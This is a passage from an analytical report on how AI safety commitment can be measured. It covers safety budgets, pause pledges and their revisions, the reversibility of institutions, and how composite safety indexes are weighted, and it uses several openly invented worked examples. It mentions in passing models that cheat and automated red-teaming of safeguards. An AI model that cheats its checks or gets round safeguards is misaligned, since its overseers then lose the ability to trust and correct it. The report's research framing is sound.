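Support for AI in general is far larger. The administration's Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up science, is a $5 billion initiative that has funded nearly 300 research efforts, according to Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*. Even if that money were spread over ten years, the centre's $10 million would equal only 2% of the amount for each year. Federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed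 scientific research*, so the $5 billion does not reflect generosity to science as a whole.

Comparisons with other governments are harder. The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act and also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so its total staff and budget greatly overstate what it devotes to safety. Singapore gave the role of AI safety institute to an existing university research centre, whose budget also pays for other work on digital trust. Military and intelligence agencies may also test advanced models, but no public budget itemises that spending. A ranking of countries by their institutes' budgets would therefore partly reflect how far each country keeps its safety work in one separate organisation.

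Some of this spending doesn't take much political determination either, because the industry that these bodies examine wants them to grow. TechUK had asked for more money for the British institute, and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

### Whether a third is the right share

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and other researchers have called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Like the Abuja target for health spending, this proposed norm does not depend on what others spend.

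A fixed share has some advantages. It grows with the company, so a developer that doubles its research on more capable models has to do much more on safety as well. It is also simple enough for the public to remember. And it could ease competitive pressure. A developer that moved a third of its research budget to safety on its own might fall behind its rivals, but if all of them did so, none would lose much ground to the others. This would work only if developers could check each other's spending, which they can't do at present.

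The strongest objection to the norm is that companies can meet it by relabeling spending as safety. In Britain's autumn package, safety's share is about 59%, easily enough to meet the norm, if everything that techUK classes as AI security counts, but only about 17%, roughly half of what the norm requires, if the AI Security Institute alone counts.

Developers also differ in how much safety work they need. A company that makes small translation models would struggle to spend a third of its research budget usefully on safety, while a company close to building systems that can improve themselves might need to spend far more. A fixed share ignores efficiency. If one developer finds a cheap way to stop its models from cheating and another spends ten times as much without success, the second comes closer to meeting the norm. A fixed share also leaves out sacrifices outside research, such as Anthropic's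 pause on new features.

The one-third norm is easier to defend for public funders than for companies. Companies already have good reasons to pay for research that improves their products, so public money can do the most good on research they have little reason to fund. A third is still a reasonable minimum for the few developers of the most capable models, provided that someone other than the developers decides what counts as safety spending. The norm works less well as a measure of commitment, because a developer that spends 34% on work it would have done anyway may care less about safety than one that spends 20% on work that earns it nothing.

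### Nine developers are too few

A researcher might prefer to predict what each AI developer would spend on safety given its circumstances, as others have done for governments' spending on HIV. The table shows an attempt with nine developers, using invented figures. The best-fitting formula is *ŷ* = 50 + 100*x*, where *x* is the research budget in billions of dollars and *ŷ* is predicted safety spending in millions. The last column shows the residuals if the largest developer, here called Giant, halves its safety spending and nobody else changes anything.

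| Developer | Research budget ($bn) | Safety spending ($m) | Residual ($m) | Residual after Giant's cut ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 225 | +75 | −35 |
| B | 2 | 170 | −80 | −133 |
| C | 2 | 290 | +40 | −13 |
| D | 3 | 420 | +70 | +75 |
| E | 3 | 290 | −60 | −55 |
| F | 4 | 360 | −90 | −28 |
| G | 4 | 500 | +50 | +112 |
| H | 5 | 535 | −15 | +105 |
| Giant | 21 | 2,160 | +10 | −28 |

Giant cuts its safety spending by $1,080 million, but its residual falls by only $38 million. Giant is so much larger than the other developers that the formula passes close to it whatever it spends, so its predicted spending falls almost as much as its actual spending. Developer A drops from first place to seventh without changing anything, and H rises from sixth to second.

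The cut would be visible if each developer's spending were predicted from a formula fitted to the other eight, as Desmond and colleagues did with countries. Giant's predicted spending would then be $1,879 million, and it would fall $799 million short of that. But this prediction assumes that a pattern among companies with budgets of $1 billion to $5 billion continues in a straight line up to $21 billion, and none of the data can test this assumption.

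The formula also leaves out other circumstances that affect safety spending. A fairer one might add revenue and total computing power, for a total of three controls. The researcher would then have to estimate four numbers from nine companies, one for each control plus a constant. On average, four-ninths of any change in a company's spending would show up in its own prediction. If a typical developer spent another $90 million on safety, its predicted spending would rise by $40 million and its residual by only $50 million. With 84 cases, the number of countries in Galárraga and colleagues' study of HIV funding, the prediction would rise by about $4 million.

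A formula fitted to so few cases can also look good when it is worthless. Three controls unrelated to safety, such as the number of letters in each company's name, would still explain 37.5% of the variation on average, because the expected share is the number of controls divided by one less than the number of cases, or 3/8. Galárraga and colleagues' formula explained 35%, but with their 84 countries, three meaningless controls would be expected to explain less than 4%.

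Collecting five years of data would give 45 rows in the spreadsheet but still only nine companies. It would, however, show whether each one was devoting a larger share of its resources to safety than before. To make either kind of comparison possible, developers would need to disclose:

- their total research spending and computing power
- what they spent on safety under agreed headings, with legally required work listed separately
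- the time that staff spent on safety, so that a three-month transfer counts as three months
- what they actually spent by the end of the year, as well as what they planned, with an outside auditor checking both

Governments could require these disclosures from every company above a certain size. With forty developers and three controls, a change in a typical company's spending would shift its own predicted spending by only about a tenth as much. But fewer than forty companies train the most advanced models, and adding much smaller ones to the sample would bring back the problem of Giant. Prediction may never work well for AI developers, but the disclosures would still let anyone compare a developer's safety spending with its spending the year before and with what it had promised.

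## Institutions, and how hard they are to undo

Anthropic's transfer of 150 engineers in 2026 was over within months. Laws, public bodies and written procedures usually last longer. They are also harder to fake than speeches, because somebody has to draft the rules, overcome objections and hire people to apply them. They can also bind successors, since a new minister can ignore her predecessor's speeches but has to win a vote to repeal a law.

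Institutions are good evidence of what their founders wanted, but weaker evidence about whoever is in charge now. A government that inherits a strict AI law would do well on an index that counts laws, even if it would repeal that law if it had the votes. Institutions also vary greatly in how binding they are. An index that gives one point each for a company policy and a statute treats them as equal, even though the company can quickly rewrite its policy but cannot rewrite the statute.

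### Why sincere promises get broken

The best plan to announce is sometimes not the best plan to carry out later. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes sensible. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams. A law against building houses there avoids the problem because, as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, without houses there is no need for flood relief later.

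An AI developer that promises to pause can end up in the same position. The figures here are invented.

1. In January the developer promises that if one of its models becomes able to help people make biological weapons, it will pause until its safeguards are ready.
2. People believe the promise. Researchers accept lower pay to work there, and cautious customers sign long contracts. This is worth $300 million to the developer.
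3. In September a model reaches the threshold, and the safeguards need another four months. Pausing would cost $200 million in lost sales.
4. The developer keeps the $300 million whatever it does now, so it weighs only the $200 million against the harm that a pause would prevent. It values preventing that harm at $150 million, so it decides not to pause.
5. If researchers and customers can work this out in January, they don't believe the promise, and the developer never gets the $300 million.

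A developer that could bind itself would gain $250 million overall (300 + 150 − 200). A law that fined it $100 million for breaking the promise would be enough to bind it, because pausing would then be the cheaper choice in September.

Kydland and Prescott show where the two decisions differ. Let π₁ and π₂ be the policies in two periods, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what other people do in those periods, and *S* the value of the result. People's choices depend on the policies they expect, so *x*₁ = *X*₁(π₁, π₂) and *x*₂ = *X*₂(*x*₁, π₁, π₂). Someone who chooses π₂ only when the second period arrives will set

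∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂π₂ + ∂*S*/∂π₂ = 0.

Someone who chooses the whole plan in advance adds another term to the left-hand side:

∂*X*₁/∂π₂ · (∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + ∂*S*/∂*x*₂ · ∂*X*₂/∂*x*₁).

The first factor, ∂*X*₁/∂π₂, is how much the expected later policy affects what people do earlier. In the developer's case, it is how much an expected September pause affects what researchers and customers decide in January. By September they have already decided, so the developer leaves the term out.

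The developer in the example values safety the same amount throughout, and it isn't short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem arises even when goals are fixed and everyone knows what effects policies will have. A broken promise therefore doesn't prove that the promise was a lie. But an actor that expects to break its promise has little reason to let someone else enforce it, so accepting a real constraint is good evidence of commitment.

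### Reputation and constraint

*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) studies a king's promises to repay his debts. A ruler can persuade lenders to trust him by building a record of repayment, or by accepting rules that he cannot break. North and Weingast think the record alone has seldom been enough. A ruler who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but one who may lose his throne in a war will care more about money now than about loans in ten years. Rulers also turned on their lenders when they found better ones. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

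The Stuart kings obtained most of their loans by threats. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the kind of people who lent the Crown money. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years. England was at war for most of that time, so the government had more reason to borrow, but earlier kings had also been desperate for money and lenders had refused them.

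A developer in a close race resembles a king at war. If it thinks it must keep up with its rivals to survive, it will give little weight to what people will think of it in five years. A promise to pause is also most likely to come due during a close race, so reputation is weakest when the public most needs it. In North and Weingast's account, reputation still has some use, and institutions support it by holding the ruler to his word in situations where reputation alone would fail.

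They add that a constitution works only if the main parties have reasons to keep to it after agreeing to it. For AI, a law that allows a regulator to fine a developer works only if the regulator is willing to do so, even when the developer is a national champion and a minister is pressing for leniency.

### What to count

Most scorecards record whether an institution exists. It also matters whether anyone uses it and whether it would survive if the government's or company's leaders changed their minds.

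| Institution | On paper | In use | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | | | |
| AI safety institute | Ministers have announced it | It tests models, and developers fix what it finds | A statute created it, so closing it takes a vote |
| Law in force | Its start date has passed | Companies report incidents and officials investigate | Only the legislature can repeal or delay it |
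| Audit duty | The law requires audits | Auditors have found and reported problems | Companies cannot get out of it or shop for a lenient auditor |
| Power to fine | The law sets penalties | The regulator has fined a company, or a company has changed its ways to avoid a fine | Ministers cannot order the regulator to let a company off |
| **Developers** | | | |
| Safety framework | The company has published one | It has delayed or changed a release | Weakening it requires the consent of someone outside management |
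| Board oversight | The board must approve certain decisions | The board has refused something | Management cannot replace the directors who refused |
| Whistleblower rules | Staff have a channel and a promise of protection | Staff use it, and the company acts on what they report | The law protects them whatever the company decides |
| Outside audit | The company has hired an auditor | The auditor sees what it asks to see and publishes criticism | The law requires the audit, or a long contract does |

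The middle column is hard to interpret when an institution has never used its power. A regulator that has never fined anybody may be timid, or companies may be obeying because they fear it. A board that has never refused a release may approve whatever managers propose, or managers may withdraw proposals they know it would reject. Minutes and correspondence could distinguish these cases, but outsiders seldom see them.

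Safety frameworks have also become weaker evidence of a developer's commitment, because the law increasingly requires them. Anthropic (2026) notes that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice have begun to require the most advanced developers to have frameworks for catastrophic risk. However, a company subject to these laws can no longer go without a framework, though it can still weaken the one it has.

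### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The original text, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

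Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the most demanding safeguards are among the recommendations. It gave several reasons for the change:

- If a careful developer pauses and others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most advanced models.
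- Capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which is no longer compatible with a strong case that the risk is low but does not prove that it is high.
- Governments had done less about AI safety than it had hoped.
- It might be impossible for one company to meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

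According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition". In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI give another reason, which is a problem with the old policy. They explain that a company that must pause when it declares that a model has crossed a threshold has an incentive not to declare it.

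The argument about rivals is serious, but it applied just as much in 2023, and Anthropic had provided for it. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and the second extended this to any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. By 2026, however, the demanding thresholds were closer, and Anthropic wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Anthropic acted much like the developer in the example, except that it withdrew its promise before it came due instead of breaking it.

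Many critics think Anthropic broke its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. A commenter on his post on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it had. If so, the staff were describing the policy as unbreakable even though the company could change it.

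Anthropic has abandoned its unconditional pledge, as the press reported, but the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched their safeguards. Both promises apply only to models that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model that could do the work of a world-class weapons biologist, but not that of Anthropic's research staff, would not trigger either one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

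Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a lead and whether its rivals' arguments are strong, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know. An outsider could therefore almost never show that it had broken either promise.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they think an honest admission is better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already doubted that it would pause. They also value the new requirements to publish a list of safety goals and to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. They still think Anthropic could have made more promises, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, without waiting for its rivals.

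### Who can change the policy

Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders appointed by the company to look after its public mission. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice to the public.

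If Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely on the ground that other companies' models are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve its risk report. This gives the trust some power, but the veto is a weak constraint because the board only has to consult the trust about amendments, and so could remove the veto without the trust's consent.

Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, and a ninth followed in July. Five of the nine appeared in less than five months. Some amendments made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that gave the trust the right to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered employees with sophisticated means of stealing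 a model. It argued that few employees had such means and that theft was not the most likely route to the harms in question. In July 2026 it stopped requiring that all staff with ordinary clearance see the full risk reports and instead set a minimum of 200 employees.

Frequent amendment can be reasonable, since a policy written for the chatbots of 2023 would fit the AI agents of 2026 poorly. The problem is that Anthropic can loosen the policy as easily as it can tighten it. It could fix this by letting the board tighten the rules at will but requiring the trust's consent, and perhaps three months' public notice, to loosen them. Some changes would be hard to classify as either, but the trust could decide those cases too.

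There is fairly good evidence that the company uses the policy. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. In 2024 it reported its own lapses, including a round of tests it finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work. By its own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met a goal it had set for itself in October, nearly three months early. To meet it, the company built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards and compared the system with the outside hackers it pays to do the same.

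On November 30, 2026, Anthropic went further than its scaling policy requires. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models and put off training its next one. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's voluntary measures as steps "which we hope to formalize over time". Until then, Anthropic can drop the waiting period, which it calls an experiment, more easily than it can amend the scaling policy.

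The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that a 14-day waiting period is absurdly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI must go through six generations of improving itself, in which case the waiting periods would add at most 84 days. Amodei wants the law to do more than his company has done voluntarily. His proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, which would remove the company's main reason for not binding itself.

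### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attribute similar retreats to three other developers, and the companies' own frameworks partly support this. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause narrower than the word "abandoned" suggests.

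Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, listed pausing development as one possible response if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 revision weakened this pledge, which had never been firm, by adding that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted something similar. Meta started with the plainest rule. Its first framework, in February 2025, called for it to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce.

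Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all made their standards depend partly on what their rivals do. Each company's clause on this is reasonable by itself, but together the clauses mean that one careless developer could allow the others to be less careful, though OpenAI, at least, would still have to be more careful than that developer.

### Institutes and laws

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and both renamed them in 2025. Neither government needed a vote to do so. Britain's institute is part of a government department. The American one, inside the standards agency NIST, grew out of an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. The Commerce Department then renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models for dangers such as helping with cyberattacks and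 biological weapons, but its tasks now include assessing foreign rivals' models and protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

The American institute kept testing models, but its purpose partly changed. An index based only on whether a country has such an institute would miss this and give the United States the same score before and after the change, while one based on the institute's name would wrongly count it as abolished. A better indicator would cover which models the institute has tested, what it looked for, and whether any developer held back a release because of its tests. The bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026 would make the American centre harder to close by writing it into law, but a future administration could still tell it to test for something else.

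Counting a law as a single unit is risky because some parts may become enforceable while others are delayed. Under the EU's AI Act, duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were also due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

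Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. It is a stricter commitment than the voluntary audits in the White House Accord because companies cannot withdraw from it. But nobody has carried out an audit under it yet, and the distant start date gives opponents time to weaken or delay it. EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems after they had become law.

### A reversibility test

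Anyone scoring an institution can ask who can undo it, how fast, and what they would lose by doing so. The answers matter most when the people who can undo it would also gain from undoing it.

| Institution | Who can undo it | How fast | At what cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Its board, after consulting the trust | On the day it publishes a new version | Criticism and lost trust, but no penalty under the policy |
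| Britain's AI Security Institute | Ministers | Probably within months | The loss of expert staff, and embarrassment after promising more money |
| The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models | The European Parliament and member governments, on a proposal from the Commission | Usually a year or more, though the delay to high-risk duties took less | A public fight among 27 countries and several parties |
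| Illinois's audit duty | The state legislature and governor, or Congress by overriding state law | One legislative session | A recorded vote against a measure that voters tend to like |

On this test, the EU's power to fine is the hardest of the four to undo and Anthropic's policy is the easiest. Illinois's law would be nearly as hard to undo as the EU's, except that Congress considered overriding state AI laws in 2025. Britain's institute is easier to undo than either law but harder than Anthropic's policy, because ministers would have to close a body with skilled staff and supporters in the industry it tests, while Anthropic only has to edit a document.

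Anthropic seems to have lost little by dropping its pledge. Nine months later it sold shares to the public and was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading, before settling at around $1.3 trillion. It might have been worth more if it had kept the pledge, but there is little sign that investors punished it. They don't seem to punish caution much either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on news of the November delay, even as criticism mounted from the AI safety community, once the company's closest ally. If Anthropic now depends more on shareholders than on that community, its position is a little like that of Edward I after the Italian merchants arrived.

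The test can also make an institution look stronger than it is, because people can make a rule ineffective without repealing it. The Commission can decide not to use its power to fine without a vote, and an Illinois auditor could approve everything it sees. The same questions therefore apply to enforcement, namely who can decide not to act and whether anybody would notice.

Irreversibility isn't always good. Rules for a technology that changes every few months will contain mistakes, and a mistake in a statute may last for years. A government that waits to legislate until it understands the problem may be more committed to safety than one that rushes to pass a bad law. But the case for waiting is weaker for rules about process, such as reporting incidents or letting an outsider check the tests, because they stay useful even when the tests change.

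### Institutions in place of action

Creating an institution can also be a way to avoid acting. Leaders can announce it and then answer later questions by pointing to it. The standard example among governments is the anti-corruption agencies without money or power that Post and colleagues describe.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, a well-documented example among AI developers, would have scored well on almost any checklist of safety commitments in 2023, even though OpenAI reportedly gave it far less computing power than promised. OpenAI may not have planned this, but while the team existed, it made the company look more committed to safety than its allocation of chips did.

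A scorer can guard against this by asking what an institution has stopped, delayed or changed, and can ask the same about audits. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe, so Anthropic could pass every year while its models became steadily more dangerous.

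## Combining indicators into one index

Anthropic's yearly outside review, Illinois's audit law and the £60 million a year that Britain planned to give its AI institute may all be evidence of commitment, but they have no common unit. To rank companies or countries on such evidence, researchers have to give each piece a numerical score and a weight. Two researchers with the same facts can choose different scores or weights and produce different rankings.

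### From raw facts to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two invented AI developers, North and South. She would typically go through six steps:

1. Choose the indicators. She picks the number of outside tests before each release, the share of staff who work on safety, and the quality of the safety framework.
2. Score each one. She counts the tests and the staff, and asks experts to rate the frameworks from 0 to 4.
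3. Rescale the scores so that she can compare them. On each indicator the lowest developer in the industry gets 0 and the highest gets 100, so the rescaled score is 100 × (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest).
4. Decide how much weight each indicator gets.
5. Aggregate, which usually means taking the average.
6. Decide what to do about missing data.

| Indicator | Industry range | North | South | North, rescaled | South, rescaled |
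|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | 0 to 10 | 6 | 2 | 60 | 20 |
| Safety staff | 0% to 20% | 4% | 10% | 20 | 50 |
| Framework rating | 0 to 4 | 3 | 2 | 75 | 50 |
| Average | | | | 52 | 40 |

North scores higher than South, 52 to 40, if the three indicators count equally. If staff counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, South scores higher, 44 to 39.

Rescaling also makes each developer's score depend on the others. If the developer with the largest share of safety staff cut that share from 20% to 10%, South's average would rise from 40 to 57 even though South had changed nothing.

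The choice of scale can matter just as much with real data. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a ranking of 40 countries from a group of Chinese research institutes, includes a count of research papers on AI safety. China leads with 9,521, followed by the United States with 9,319 and Germany with 1,816. Germany would score 19 out of 100 if the scale showed each country's count as a percentage of the leader's, but about 95 if it showed the percentage of other countries that each country beats. The index also measures the share of a country's AI papers that deal with safety. Singapore ranks first on this measure, with 9.1%, and Saudi Arabia ranks second with only 217 safety papers. This measure adjusts for the size of a country's research effort, much as the HIV studies adjusted for income.

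Missing data causes the most trouble when companies can choose what to disclose. If South kept its staff share secret and the researcher scored it as zero, South's average would fall from 40 to 23. She could leave undisclosed indicators out of a company's average, but then North could raise its average from 52 to 68 by keeping its own weak figure secret.

Wang and colleagues scored missing evidence about the security of model weights as zero, which treats secrecy as neglect. The Future of Life Institute leaves investment in that security out of its index because companies so rarely disclose it, and instead considers how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This approach can leave out something very important. Publishing a range would be more honest. If South disclosed nothing about its staff, its score would be between 23 and 57.

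### When strength can't make up for weakness

The usual way to aggregate is a weighted average:

*S* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here each *x* is a rescaled indicator and each *w* is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. A strong result on one indicator can make up for a weak result on another. A weakest-link rule does not allow this:

*S* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Imagine a developer that scores 90 for testing, 90 for outside audits and 0 for security, because anyone could steal its models. A second developer scores 60 on all three. Both average 60, but under the weakest-link rule, which uses only the lowest score, the first gets 0 and the second gets 60.

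The weakest-link rule makes sense when every part is necessary. Thorough tests don't protect the public from a thief who strips out a model's safeguards. But the rule ignores most of what a developer does, so the first developer could stop testing altogether without losing a point. One badly chosen indicator could also decide the whole score. A compromise is to let the weakest part cap the average:

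*S* = min(average, weakest part + *c*)

If *c* is 30, the first developer gets 30 and the second keeps its 60. The first can then raise its score only by improving its security, which is what it most needs to do.

A researcher can also keep the indicators separate, as Desmond and colleagues did with their three HIV outcomes. This is the safest choice when nobody can justify a set of weights, but few newspapers would report six separate tables.

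### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute builds its index by averaging expert grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Two of the indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, were new. Seven outside experts in machine learning and AI governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It still listed this edition as current in early December 2026.

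| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
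| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Reviewers graded against absolute standards, so a company's grade doesn't change when a rival improves, whereas North's or South's would. But the institute set no weights within a domain, so two reviewers could agree on every fact and still give different grades. Suppose a company deserves an A (4 points) for its own tests of dangerous capabilities and a D (1 point) for letting outsiders test its models. A reviewer who weights the first at 80% would give the company 3.4 points, while one who weights it at 20% would give 1.6.

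The institute wanted reviewers to be free to emphasise whatever they considered most critical, and it acknowledges that this makes the grades less consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so existential safety may have the lowest grades partly because the reviewers who graded it were stricter.

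The domains count equally, although they contain between four and ten indicators. If a reviewer gives equal weight to every indicator in a domain, each of the four on existential safety is worth about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing about 1.7%. Support for outside safety research would then count two and a half times as much as publishing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model. It seems right that research support counts for more, but the difference depends on how the institute sorted its indicators into domains. If it had split existential safety into two domains, each of those indicators would have counted for more.

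The institute's publications are inconsistent on some details. The scale on its web page has only whole letters, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F. The scale in the two-page summary and the full report includes pluses and minuses, up to 4.3 for an A+, and the published grades fit that scale. According to the text of all three, no company got above a C- for existential safety, but in the full report's tables none got above a D+. OpenAI's 2.28 is also listed as a C+ in one passage of the full report and as a C in its tables.

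OpenAI's grade is uncertain because its score of 2.28 is just below 2.3, where a C+ starts. All nine overall grades in the table are consistent with rounding down, which would give OpenAI a C. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail. Two of the headline results, that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed, therefore depend on the rounding rule.

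Small changes between editions mean little for the same reason. OpenAI had 2.31 points and a C+ in the December 2025 edition, and a drop of 0.03 points lowered its grade. The institute also added two indicators and a new reviewer between the editions. Meta's rise of two places looks less impressive because only 0.07 points had separated fourth place from sixth in December. The declines of xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost more than half a point, are harder to dismiss.

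### Changing the weights

Anyone can use the published letter grades to test other weights. The table below converts each grade to points and compares three sets of weights. In the last column, current harms count for half of the total and the other five domains for 10% each.

| Company | Equal weights | Only risk assessment and safety frameworks | Half on current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
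| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.30 | 2.06 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.15 | 1.97 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.35 | 1.09 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The equal-weight scores are 0.06 to 0.31 points below the published scores, presumably because the institute also rounded the domain grades down. The differences put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, which led by only 0.01 points in the published scores.

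The top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, stay in that order under almost any weighting of the domains. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic only in risk assessment, where both have a C+, so the gap must be less than 0.4 points. If the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would have to count for at least 57% before OpenAI could come first. Google DeepMind doesn't have a higher letter grade than OpenAI in any domain.

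Lower in the ranking, the weights matter more. If only risk assessment and safety frameworks count, xAI moves from seventh place to fifth, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, because it has run some tests and, unlike them, has published a framework. If current harms get half the weight, both Chinese companies overtake Meta, which lost marks partly because of children's safety. Both changes hold for any domain scores that fit the published letter grades and totals, so they don't depend on rounding. Someone who cares mainly about how products behave today has good reason to rank these companies differently from someone who cares mainly about preparation for future dangers.

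Replacing the average would change the results far more than reweighting it. Under the weakest-link rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind would get a D and the other six companies would fail. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing would not affect its overall grade.

### Whether the parts belong together

The weights have little effect on the top of the ranking because companies that do well in one domain mostly do well in the others. The six domains may therefore contain less separate information than they appear to.

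Factor analysis is a way to check this. Pupils who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry, and those who are good at French tend to be good at Spanish. A researcher who saw only their marks could infer that two underlying abilities, or factors, explain most of the results in the four subjects. With a single factor, the model is

*x*ᵢ = *λ*ᵢ*f* + *e*ᵢ

- *x*ᵢ is a pupil's mark in subject *i*, rescaled so that every subject has the same average and spread.
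- *f* is the pupil's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly.
- *λ*ᵢ is the loading, or how closely marks in that subject follow the ability.
- *e*ᵢ is everything else that affects the mark.

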